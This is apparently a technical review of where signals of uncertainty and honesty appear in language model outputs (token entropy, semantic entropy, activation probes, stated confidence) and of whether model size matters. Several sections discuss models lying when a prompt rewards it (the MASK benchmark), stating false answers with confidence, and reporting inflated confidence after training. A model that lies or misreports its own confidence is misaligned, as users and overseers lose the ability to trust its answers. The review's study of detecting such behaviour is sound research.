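# Where signals of uncertainty and honesty appear in language model outputs, and whether model size changes this

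## What the signals are and what counts as their location

A large language model answers a question one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that show which answers to doubt. They have found them in the probabilities the model assigns to single tokens, in summaries of those probabilities over a phrase or a whole answer, in the confidence the model expresses in words, and in the numerical states inside the network. It is not obvious which of these is the best place to look, or whether the same place is best in small and large models.

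Most of the published measurements come from open models with roughly 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can read the full probabilities and internal states of an open model. Commercial services expose at most the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) used only those.

### Probabilities over the next token

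At each step the network takes in the question $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$, and computes one number, a logit, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$. The softmax function turns the logits $z_t$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_t(v) = \frac{\exp(z_{t,v}/\tau)}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(z_{t,u}/\tau)}$$

The software samples the next token from this distribution, or takes the most likely one, and appends it to the text. The network then repeats the calculation. The operator sets the temperature $\tau$. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and a high one spreads it out, but neither changes the tokens' ranking by probability.

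Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of this distribution at one position, here in bits:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\,\log_2 p_t(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and one bit when two tokens share it equally. Summing over only the 20 most likely tokens loses very little when entropy is used to separate right answers from wrong ones. When Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recomputed the entropies of one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, over its full vocabulary, the most common summaries of those entropies separated the answers almost exactly as well as they had with 20 tokens. Temperature matters more. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that the fixed temperatures researchers use by habit gave misleading confidence values in three models of 7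 to 8 billion parameters, and that fitting a single temperature on a separate set of questions improved those values.

Unlike entropy, the log-probability of a token, $\log p_t(y_t)$, depends on which token the model produces. Suppose a model has written "The capital of Australia is" and gives Sydney a probability of 0.55, Canberra 0.25, Melbourne 0.15 and Perth 0.05. The entropy at this position is 1.60 bits whichever city follows. The negative log-probability is 0.86 bits if the model writes Sydney and 2 bits if it writes Canberra, so the correct answer gets the worse score here.

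To score a whole answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, one adds up the log-probabilities:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_t(y_t)$$

Each additional token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, so long answers look less likely than short ones. The usual fix is to divide the sum by $L$. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but concede that it has some empirical success and little theoretical justification.

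Papers use the names of these scores inconsistently, so a reader who compares results across papers has to check the formula each time. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses "perplexity" for the average negative log-probability, while Memoli Buffa and Del Corro follow the older convention and exponentiate that average (the ranking of answers is the same either way). *LProp* (2026) uses "Token Entropy" for an average over all positions. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) lists a "maximum token log-probability" that scores a sentence by its *least* likely token.

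### From tokens to a span

A span-level aggregate reduces the token values in a stretch of text to one number. Common choices are the mean, the maximum, the sum and, for probabilities, the minimum. The stretch may be the whole output or only the answer span, which is the tokens that state the answer.

In an invented example, a model answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The seven tokens, including the full stop, have entropies of 0.10, 0.05, 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 1.60 and 0.06 bits. The model then writes thirty more tokens about Sydney's harbour, each with an entropy of 0.05 bits.

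| Aggregate of token entropy (bits) | Seven tokens | Thirty-seven tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Maximum | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Answer span ("Sydney") | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Sum | 1.90 | 3.40 |

The model's uncertainty about the capital is the same in both columns, but the mean has fallen by two thirds, which would look like growing confidence, and the sum has nearly doubled, which would look like growing doubt. The maximum and the answer-span value agree here only because the city is the most uncertain token. If the model had been uncertain how to begin the sentence, with 2.00 bits on "The", the maximum would have been 2.00 and would have reflected a choice of wording. The answer-span value avoids this problem but requires a rule for finding the span, which is easy in a one-fact sentence and much harder in a page of reasoning.

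### Repeated answers, stated confidence and probes

A token probability mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the phrasing, as the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out. "Paris" and "It's Paris" compete for probability although they are the same answer. Semantic entropy is an attempt to remove the phrasing. In the procedure of Farquhar and colleagues, the model answers the same question several times (ten in their main experiments), and a second model groups the answers, placing two together when each implies the other in the context of the question. The probabilities within each group $C_i$ are summed and rescaled to add up to one, and the entropy of the groups is

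$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\log P(C_i \mid x)$$

If a service doesn't provide the probabilities, the share of answers in each group can be used to estimate $P(C_i \mid x)$. If six of ten answers name Sydney, three Canberra and one Melbourne, semantic entropy is 1.30 bits, regardless of how the answers are worded. The method can group answers incorrectly. For example, when Llama 2 70B was asked for the launch date of a British broadcaster's digital service, it sometimes gave the exact date and sometimes only the year. The method counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

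Token entropy limits semantic entropy. If both describe the same distribution, the entropy over meanings cannot exceed the entropy over complete token strings, which equals the expected sum of the token entropies at each step. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) gives an example that is hard to reconcile with this limit. A model of 0.5 billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five further samples were D, A, B, D and C, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. Mudgal interprets this as the model being confident about the token and unsure about the answer. But a short answer whose every token has a probability above 0.999 should come out the same almost every time. The two numbers seem more likely to describe different distributions, because of some difference in prompt or decoding settings, so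 the example is weak evidence that token entropy misses uncertainty that sampling detects.

Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "I am 90% sure" or "probably". A researcher reads off the number, or assigns one to the phrase. The model generates these words by next-token prediction, like any others, so "90%" is not guaranteed to match the probabilities of the answer's tokens. P(True) is a hybrid of stated confidence and token scores. The researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and records the probability of the token for "true". This score comes from the model's response to a question about the answer, not from the tokens of the answer itself.

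A probe reads the activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes at each token on the way to its output. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, describe probes as small classifiers trained on a model that itself stays fixed. With the activations of $N$ tokens stacked in a matrix $X$, their basic form is

$$f(X) = \langle W, \phi(X) \rangle + b$$

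where $\phi$ pools the tokens into one summary, for instance their average, and training sets the weights $W$ and the offset $b$. A further function can turn the result into a probability. What a probe detects depends on what its makers trained it to predict. *LProp* trains its own reader on whether answers were wrong, and compares it with an earlier kind of probe whose target was the semantic entropy score. Both take activations as input, but only the first has ever seen a correctness label.

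### Accuracy, calibrated uncertainty and honesty

An answer is accurate if it is right. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that about 70% of answers given with 70% confidence are right. A model is honest if what it says agrees with what it believes. Papers often conflate these three properties. The word "belief" also needs some care when applied to a program.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates accuracy from honesty most clearly, using a truth $T$, a belief $B$ and a statement $S$. The model is accurate when $B$ matches $T$. It lies when $S$ differs from $B$ and is meant to make someone accept $S$. The paper defines belief by behaviour, as the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions. The test puts such questions to the model several times and separately gives it a prompt with a reason to say something false, such as drafting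 a press statement for a client. Another model then extracts $S$ and $B$ from the replies. This automated pipeline agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 cases, which is decent, but any single verdict may be wrong.

The Australian example shows that a model can have one of these properties without the others. A model that confidently answers Sydney to every neutral question is wrong but honest. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls this an "honest mistake". If the model answers Canberra to neutral questions but Sydney when the prompt rewards it, its belief is accurate and its rewarded answer is a lie. If its repeated answers split between the two cities and each claims certainty, the model misreports its own doubt even when it is right. Yona and colleagues use "faithful uncertainty" for the opposite quality, in which the doubt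 a model expresses matches the chance that it would contradict itself if asked again.

Other papers define honesty differently. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) lists truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge as aspects of honesty. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as self-knowledge (being aware of what one knows) and self-expression (conveying that knowledge faithfully). *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines it as the capacity to state both what the model believes and what is factually accurate. Under this last definition, a model that sincerely repeats an error from its training data falls short on honesty, and a model becomes more honest just by knowing more. Ren and colleagues' definition is more useful here because it allows knowledge and honesty to vary independently.

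Most of the evidence on where signals appear concerns uncertainty, presumably in part because a trivia dataset comes with its answers, whereas someone has to establish a model's beliefs case by case. But uncertainty is only part of honesty. Low entropy does not show that a model is honest, since a model that tells the same lie every time can have low token entropy and low semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that their method does not address systematically misleading output. High entropy does not show dishonesty either, because a model can be unsure and say so. Conversely, the MASK procedure for measuring lying leaves out the questions on which a model is least certain, because it records no belief and counts no lie when the model's neutral answers vary.

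### Scoring a signal: AUROC and ECE

Suppose each answer $i$ has a confidence score $s_i$ and a label $y_i$, equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the notation of *ChainUQ* (2026), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s_i > s_j \mid y_i = 1,\, y_j = 0)$$

with ties counting as half. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often you win. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For an entropy one reverses the sign, so that low entropy counts as high confidence.

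Expected calibration error sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $b$ by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The two can disagree completely. Yona and colleagues give the case of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Its ECE is zero, and its AUROC is 0.5, because the score never tells one answer from another. For the opposite case, let a model be right half the time, with a confidence of 0.95 on every right answer and 0.85 on every wrong one. AUROC is 1. With bins of width 0.1, the right answers have a gap of 0.05 and the wrong ones a gap of 0.85, and ECE is 0.45, which is terrible. (Put everything in one bin and it becomes 0.40, so the binning matters too.)

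Real models show a similar pattern. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and found confidence scores that separated right from wrong answers well but had high ECE. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found the reverse. They trained a small classifier on entropy summaries and averaged its predictions over a whole benchmark to estimate the model's accuracy there. The error of that estimate was almost unrelated to AUROC on single answers ($R^2$ below 0.1). Some estimates were good even where the classifier was close to guessing on each answer, because individual errors cancel in an average.

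Researchers disagree about which measure to prioritize. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes AUROC for not changing when a model inflates all its confidences by the same amount, and argues that it is less useful for deployment. Yona and colleagues want evaluators to move away from ECE because averaging hides how poorly a score picks out individual errors. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28% of them.

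AUROC is the better main measure for locating signals. An entropy of 1.60 bits is not a probability, so computing ECE requires converting it into one, and the result then depends partly on the conversion. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) chose AUROC because models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale but still in roughly the right order. ECE remains the appropriate measure when a user will take "90% sure" literally. The choice of measure can change which signals perform best. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), no one family of signals came out ahead on both calibration and ranking.

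### Three senses of location

A signal's location can mean its position in the text, its level of aggregation, or its channel. The position might be the first token of the answer, the name of the city, or the last token before the answer begins. The level of aggregation can be a single token, a span, a whole answer, or a set of sampled answers. The channel can be the output distribution, the activations, or the words. Any measurement involves a choice about each of these. For example, the maximum token entropy of an answer comes from the output distribution, at the level of the whole answer, and its position is the token where entropy is highest. Semantic entropy is computed over a set of sampled answers, so it has no position within a single answer.

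As a working test, a signal is at a location if a measurement there separates right from wrong answers better than measurements elsewhere do. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro show that how well token entropy separates them can depend on how it is aggregated. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the mean token entropy of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance, while the maximum reached 0.84. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the mean scored 0.73 and the maximum 0.75 for the same model. A signal's location should therefore be stated for a particular model and task, and neither benchmark alone shows that the maximum is better in general.

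A high score on this test does not show why a measurement separates right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-OSS 20B on MATH, the average negative log-probability scored 0.41, so wrong answers tended to look slightly more confident than right ones, while the sum of the same values scored 0.91. The two differ only in the division by length, so most of that 0.91 probably comes from wrong answers being longer, and a plain token count might have done nearly as well. Comparisons between channels need similar caution, because a correctness probe, unlike raw entropy, has learned from labelled answers. The same test applies to honesty when the labels mark whether each statement matches the model's belief.

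### Size and capability

Whether the best location changes as models "scale" depends on whether scale means parameter count or capability, which is how well the model performs. Training can change capability without changing parameter count. Sarfati and colleagues study an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model that its developers made from Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct outcomes. The two models are the same size but differ in skill, so parameter count cannot explain any difference in their signals. Parameter count can also be ambiguous. One model in *Know When You're Wrong* has 30 billion parameters but is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of them for each token.

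Models can also be compared by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, which rises with both the size of the network and the amount of training text. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models this way and found that accuracy rose with compute but honesty did not. Models from different developers differ in their data and later training as well. A more capable model gets different questions wrong, which can change an AUROC even if the signal's location hasn't changed.

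## Theoretical arguments about which signals can carry honesty

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue that nobody who sees only a model's text can reliably tell honest answers from plausible inventions, however large the model is, and that token entropy offers a way around this limit. If the limit on text holds, part of the question of where to look for honesty might be settled without measurement.

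### An observer who sees only the text

Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In world $w_A$ the study exists, and in world $w_B$ neither the study nor the researcher exists. The observer sees only the model's reply, without token probabilities or a record of sources. The model is a policy $\pi(r \mid q)$, a rule that gives each reply $r$ a probability given the query $q$. It does not take the state of the world as an input.

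Mason and Anand call a policy honest, within a margin $\epsilon$, if it meets two conditions. When the question has an answer, it gives a correct reply with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. When the question has none, it abstains (written $\bot$) with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. Honesty in both worlds therefore requires

$$\pi(r_{\text{corr}} \mid q) \ge 1-\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \pi(\bot \mid q) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

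The query is the same in both worlds, so both conditions apply to a single distribution. The probabilities of answering and abstaining can add up to at most one, but the conditions require them to add up to at least $2(1-\epsilon)$, which is 1.8 for a margin of $\epsilon = 0.1$. No policy can satisfy both conditions when the margin is below one half.

A search tool can return different documents in the two worlds, but Mason and Anand's other theorem describes a case where the model can't learn to use that difference. A supervisor rewards replies but can do only a limited amount of checking on each one. Suppose the model writes a plausible summary of the study that would take more checking than the supervisor can do. In both worlds the supervisor sees the same query, the same summary and no verdict from the check, so it gives the same reward. Training adjusts the model according to the reward,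 so it makes the same adjustment in both worlds, and the model never learns to give the summary in one and abstain in the other. Adding judges doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on. Neither argument involves the number of parameters, which is why Mason and Anand say the results hold at every scale.

### How much the theorems rule out

The two-worlds proof is correct given its definitions, but its conclusion depends mostly on how it defines honesty. The definition requires a correct answer whenever one exists, so a model that has never come across Dr. Yamamoto's study, and says so, counts as dishonest in $w_A$. The same reply is honest under the definition that Ren and colleagues use, which compares a model's statements with its beliefs.

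The theorem also does not rule out a model that states its own uncertainty. Suppose that 40% of the questions that look like this one refer to real studies, and in both worlds the model replies that it cannot confirm the study and puts the chance that it exists at 40%. This reply is neither a correct answer nor a plain abstention, so it fails the test in both, yet it is calibrated and could faithfully report the model's doubt. An observer cannot tell from one reply whether the 40% reflects anything inside the model. Over many replies, an observer who can look up some of the answers can check whether the stated percentages are informative.

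The two-worlds argument also applies to token entropy. If the weights and the query are the same in both worlds, the token probabilities and any entropy computed from them are the same too. Mason and Anand propose outside sources as the remedy for this problem and entropy as the remedy for the supervisor's problem. In practice, the weights usually differ between the two worlds. For example, a widely discussed study leaves traces in the training text, which can change both the model's words and its token probabilities. The argument is strongest for facts that leave no such traces, such as private or future events.

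The learning theorem concerns replies that the supervisor cannot check, but it leaves open the empirical question of whether a model that learns to admit doubt on checkable questions would do the same on others. Lean, a program that verifies proofs, confirmed that the two adjustments are identical under the stated assumptions, but the step from there to "the model cannot learn honesty" remains informal in the paper's appendix. Mason and Anand also restrict the result to supervision of a deployed system and accept that people who prepare training data may spend unlimited time on an example, which is a big concession for a theorem about learning.

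The claim about scale is true but weak. The theorems show only that there is no guarantee, and a single ambiguous question is enough to rule one out. They would still hold if a small model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.5 and a large model's had one of 0.95. So they can't be used to predict which signal will be most informative at a given size, or whether that changes with size.

### The experiment with 200 questions

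Mason and Anand put 200 questions to four models trained to follow instructions: Qwen3 4B, OLMo-3 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Half the questions had verifiable answers, including 20 about odd but true facts, such as that wombat droppings are cube-shaped. The other half had no verifiable answers, with 25 questions each on invented people and papers, invented historical events, future or private matters, and fabricated citations.

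Pooled over the models, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757. The models' self-reported confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, well below chance, so they tended to report more confidence in inventions than in facts. Mason and Anand then used entropy to choose which answers to check. With no checks, 75.8% of outcomes were right. Checking a random 30% of the answers would have raised this to about 83%. Choosing the 30% by answer length alone raised it to 87.6%, and choosing them by entropy raised it to 90.2%.

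The 0.757 AUROC also differs from those in the other studies. According to the paper's appendix, it measures how well entropy separates answerable from unanswerable questions, whether or not the model's reply was right. The models scored 75.8% overall, with abstention counted as the correct response to an unanswerable question. Even if they got every answerable question right, they must have abstained on at least 51% of the unanswerable ones to reach that score. Because those abstentions were honest refusals, 0.757 is weak evidence of how well entropy detects fabrications.

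The direction of the signal is also unclear, because two figure captions make claims that can't both be true in general. According to one, plausible fabrications are high in entropy, but according to the other, fabricated responses had lower entropy than answers to knowable questions.

The inverted self-reports are more informative than Mason and Anand suggest, because a reliably backwards score can be reversed. Treating high confidence as a warning would turn scores of 0.28 to 0.36 into 0.64 to 0.72, not far below the score for entropy. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that text carries no reliable signal, although the reversal may not hold for other questions or models.

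These results do not support an empirical claim about scale. The four models differ by a factor of two in size and come from four developers, so any effect of size would be mixed up with differences in data and training. Mason and Anand also tested entropy on five further models through a commercial service, the largest with 671 billion parameters, and report AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.88, which shows that the entropy result is not confined to small models. But they do not report how AUROC varies with size, they had access to only the five most likely tokens at each position, and several of the models are mixtures of experts, for which parameter count is ambiguous. The finding about self-reported confidence comes only from the four small models.

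### Whether entropy can move apart from correctness

Mason and Anand prefer entropy to text because a model can learn to write anything, including hedges and references, whereas under standard training it supposedly cannot change its entropy without affecting correctness. Their own results on citations contradict this. Invented citations had low entropy and real ones had higher entropy. Their explanation is that a model can produce something in the form "Smith et al., 2024" very fluently, while the details of a real reference are rare and hard to predict. They conclude that entropy measures confidence in generation and not factual truth, which seems right, but it means that the coupling fails for at least one common kind of false statement. (Small models give wrong answers at near-zero entropy on other tasks as well.)

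The size of the reversal is uncertain because the paper's breakdown of its 200 questions lists 25 on fabricated citations and no matching group on real ones. To correct for it, Mason and Anand looked up cited sources in a database and used entropy for everything else. This raised accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8% when they checked 30% of answers, but lowered it from 81.7% to 81.1% when they checked 10%.

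Multiplying all of a model's logits by ten also separates the two quantities. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1, so entropy drops, but a model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answers as before. Nothing in the architecture prevents training from changing the weights in this way. Mason and Anand leave open whether deliberately adversarial training could break the link, but ordinary training might do so if it rewards certainty.

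Refusals create a different problem, which is directly related to capability. A model that has learned to decline unanswerable questions writes "I don't know" with low entropy, just as it writes a fact it knows well. Mason and Anand point out that entropy therefore becomes worse at detecting dishonesty as models become more honest. On a test like theirs, entropy would have a lower AUROC for such a model than for one that guesses hesitantly. Someone comparing the two might conclude that the signal had moved elsewhere, when in fact the first model had started to express its uncertainty in words.

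### Gamal Eldin's opposing claim

Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, argues instead that token entropy cannot separate sound answers from invented ones in any current language model. The argument starts from the premise that a chip uses as much energy to produce a wrong token as a right one, so nothing in the hardware penalizes error. The weights, the temperature and the preceding text fully determine the entropy at each position, and from this Gamal Eldin infers that entropy is independent of whether a question goes beyond what the model has learned.

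The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The preceding text includes the question, so entropy can differ between familiar and unfamiliar questions. The same argument would imply that an image classifier can't distinguish cats from dogs, because its output depends only on its weights and the picture.

The experiment used 18 physics tasks. Six asked for textbook results, such as the period of a pendulum four times as long. Six altered a law of physics, for instance by making gravity fall off with distance to the power 2.5, and six made more extreme changes. The table gives mean token entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and the number of correct answers.

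| Model | Textbook results | Altered laws | Extreme alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.339 (4 of 6) | 0.361 (1 of 6) | 0.357 (1 of 6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.360 (4 of 6) | 0.354 (0 of 6) | 0.332 (1 of 6) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.091 (6 of 6) | 0.103 (4 of 6) | 0.102 (1 of 6) |

Accuracy varies a lot between categories while entropy barely changes, but six tasks per category are far too few to show that entropy is flat. For the 3B model, the spread of individual values implies a margin of error of roughly 0.1 nats on the difference in entropy between textbook results and altered laws, which is nearly a third of the entropy. Gamal Eldin decided in advance to call entropy flat if the category means stayed within 0.10 nats of each other. For the 70B model, whose means are all about 0.1 nats, entropy could have nearly doubled between categories and still counted as flat. Some of the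 tasks are also poor tests of correctness. One asks which physical constants would change in a spacetime with two time dimensions, and it's hard to see how a human marker could score that as simply right or wrong.

A larger test used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with 1,000 problems in each of three categories. Accuracy was 95.0% on GSM8K, 81.9% on medium MATH problems and 61.8% on the hardest MATH problems, with mean entropies of 0.172, 0.167 and 0.186 nats respectively. This fixes the problem of sample size, but the design is still flawed because Gamal Eldin compares the averages of whole categories and does not test whether wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones within a category. A confidence signal has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and entropy could do this well in one category and poorly in another even if both had the same average.

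Averaging over every token of a long solution probably also hides much of the signal. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's results for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, maximum token entropy did far better than the mean. This contradicts the claim that token entropy contains no useful information, and it suggests why Gamal Eldin's averages look so flat.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of scale. Its largest model has about 23 times as many parameters as its smallest, although the paper claims a range of two orders of magnitude. Mean entropy is similar at 3 and 8 billion parameters and less than a third as high at 70 billion. This drop does not necessarily mean the signal is weaker, because shrinking every entropy by the same factor would not change the ranking of answers, and therefore would not change the AUROC.

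### Why next-token training favours calibrated probabilities

The hardware may be indifferent to error, but the training objective is not. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large corpus by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that it assigns to the training text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat p(x)]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ is the model's. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show why this pushes towards calibration. Take the set $A$ of all texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$ and rescale everything to add up to one. At $s = 1$ the loss changes at the rate

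$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat p(A) - p(A)$$

If the model gives these texts a total probability of 0.7 but they make up 0.6 of the training distribution, the rate is 0.1, and a small reduction in $s$ lowers the loss. A model at a local minimum therefore cannot have such a gap. The result applies only to one threshold and to whole texts, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker than a low ECE.

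Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the idea to the meanings of answers. They sample many answers, group those that mean the same, and use the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They prove that this confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule of the form "whenever confidence is 70%, make every phrasing of the top answer less likely" can reduce the loss. To apply such a rule, a model has to start shifting probabilities at its first token, so it must already have some estimate of which answer it will give. That is plausible when the question is what the capital of France is, but much less plausible when the answer takes a long calculation. The theory therefore predicts that base models, which have had only pretraining, are calibrated when they answer directly. It does not predict this for models that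 reason at length first, or for models that developers have trained further by reinforcement learning.

Nakkiran and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that training finds every easy improvement. Their experiments fit this assumption fairly well. They tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four datasets, with 50 sampled answers per question, and nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those below a billion parameters. Calibration error in these models had no visible relation to accuracy. This is some of the better evidence that calibration of meanings doesn't require a large model. It doesn't show that the signal separates right answers from wrong ones equally well at every size.

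### Why grading favours guesses and confident wording

Calibrated probabilities do not make a model's text honest. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each date on its own reads like a known fact, and a reader can see the uncertainty only by comparing the attempts.

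Common grading methods encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. Guessing is therefore the better policy whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded this way.

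The same incentive can distort token probabilities. Suppose a model assigns three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which match the true chances. If it samples from this distribution, it is right 38% of the time ($0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2$). If it always gives the most likely answer, it is right 50% of the time. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore pushes all the probability onto that answer. Entropy falls from about 1.5 bits to zero, even though the model has gained no information about which answer is correct. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. This is the strongest reason to doubt that entropy still indicates correctness under ordinary training.

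Grading only the final answer rewards a model for guessing but not for sounding sure, since "probably Canberra" earns the same point as "Canberra". The pressure to sound sure more likely comes from human preferences. Developers often train models on a reward learned from people's choices between replies, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often choose confident, fluent replies over hedged ones. If so, stated confidence and token probabilities can both become inflated, but for different reasons and by different amounts.

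Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how it will be scored. A correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60% confident should abstain.

The later paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with 4,326 factual questions and four commercial models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered each question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Errors fell in every model, but so did the number of correct answers. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject this change, even though the abstentions show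 users, in the text itself, uncertainty that was previously visible only by comparing samples.

This argument does not depend on model size, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* calls it a misconception that only larger models can avoid hallucinating. Incentives could still produce an apparent effect of size. If a developer trains its larger models harder on accuracy benchmarks, their token probabilities may become less informative than those of its smaller models because of that training rather than their parameter count.

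## Which tokens and spans of an answer carry the signal

Theory does not establish where in an answer a signal should be easiest to read, so researchers have measured this by keeping a model and its answers fixed and changing only which tokens they examine.

### The exact answer tokens

Before 2024, most methods for detecting errors used the last token of the answer, the last token of the question, or an average over the whole output. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, argued that these choices miss the most informative tokens. They define the exact answer tokens as those whose replacement would change whether the answer is right, ignoring anything the model writes afterwards. For example, if a model says that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford and then describes the city, the exact answer tokens are those that make up "Hartford".

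The researchers tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without instruction tuning, on ten datasets. The models generated free-form answers, using the most likely token at each step. The researchers discarded refusals, labelled the remaining answers right or wrong (mostly with automatic rules), and trained linear probes at every layer and at a range of token positions.

In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, probes did well immediately after the question. Their AUROC fell as the model began to write, peaked at the exact answer tokens, and rose again towards the end, though not as high. Nearly all the datasets and models showed this pattern. Orgad and colleagues interpret the early signal as an estimate of whether the model can answer the question. A probe at that position cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, because it reads the activations before the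 model answers.

The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on a set of maths problems.

| Signal and where it is read | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, maths | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last generated token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
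| Mean logit, whole output | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Mean logit, exact answer | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Lowest logit, whole output | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The exact answer was the best position for the probe in every column, but its advantage over the last generated token varied from 0.02 to 0.18. The evidence for using the exact answer tokens is weaker for token scores, which improved less consistently. Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to. On that dataset, restricting the mean or the lowest logit to the exact answer did not help either model, although the probes still improved by 0.07 to 0.10.

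### Where the information at the answer comes from

A strong signal at the answer tokens may originate in earlier tokens. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) traced the signal's origin in 12 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions. They trained probes to detect false answers, then blocked attention to the question's key words so that later tokens could not take in information from them. The key words were, for example, "capital" and "South Carolina" in a question about the capital of South Carolina. Luo and colleagues call an answer question-anchored if the probe's prediction flipped after this change, and answer-anchored if it did not.

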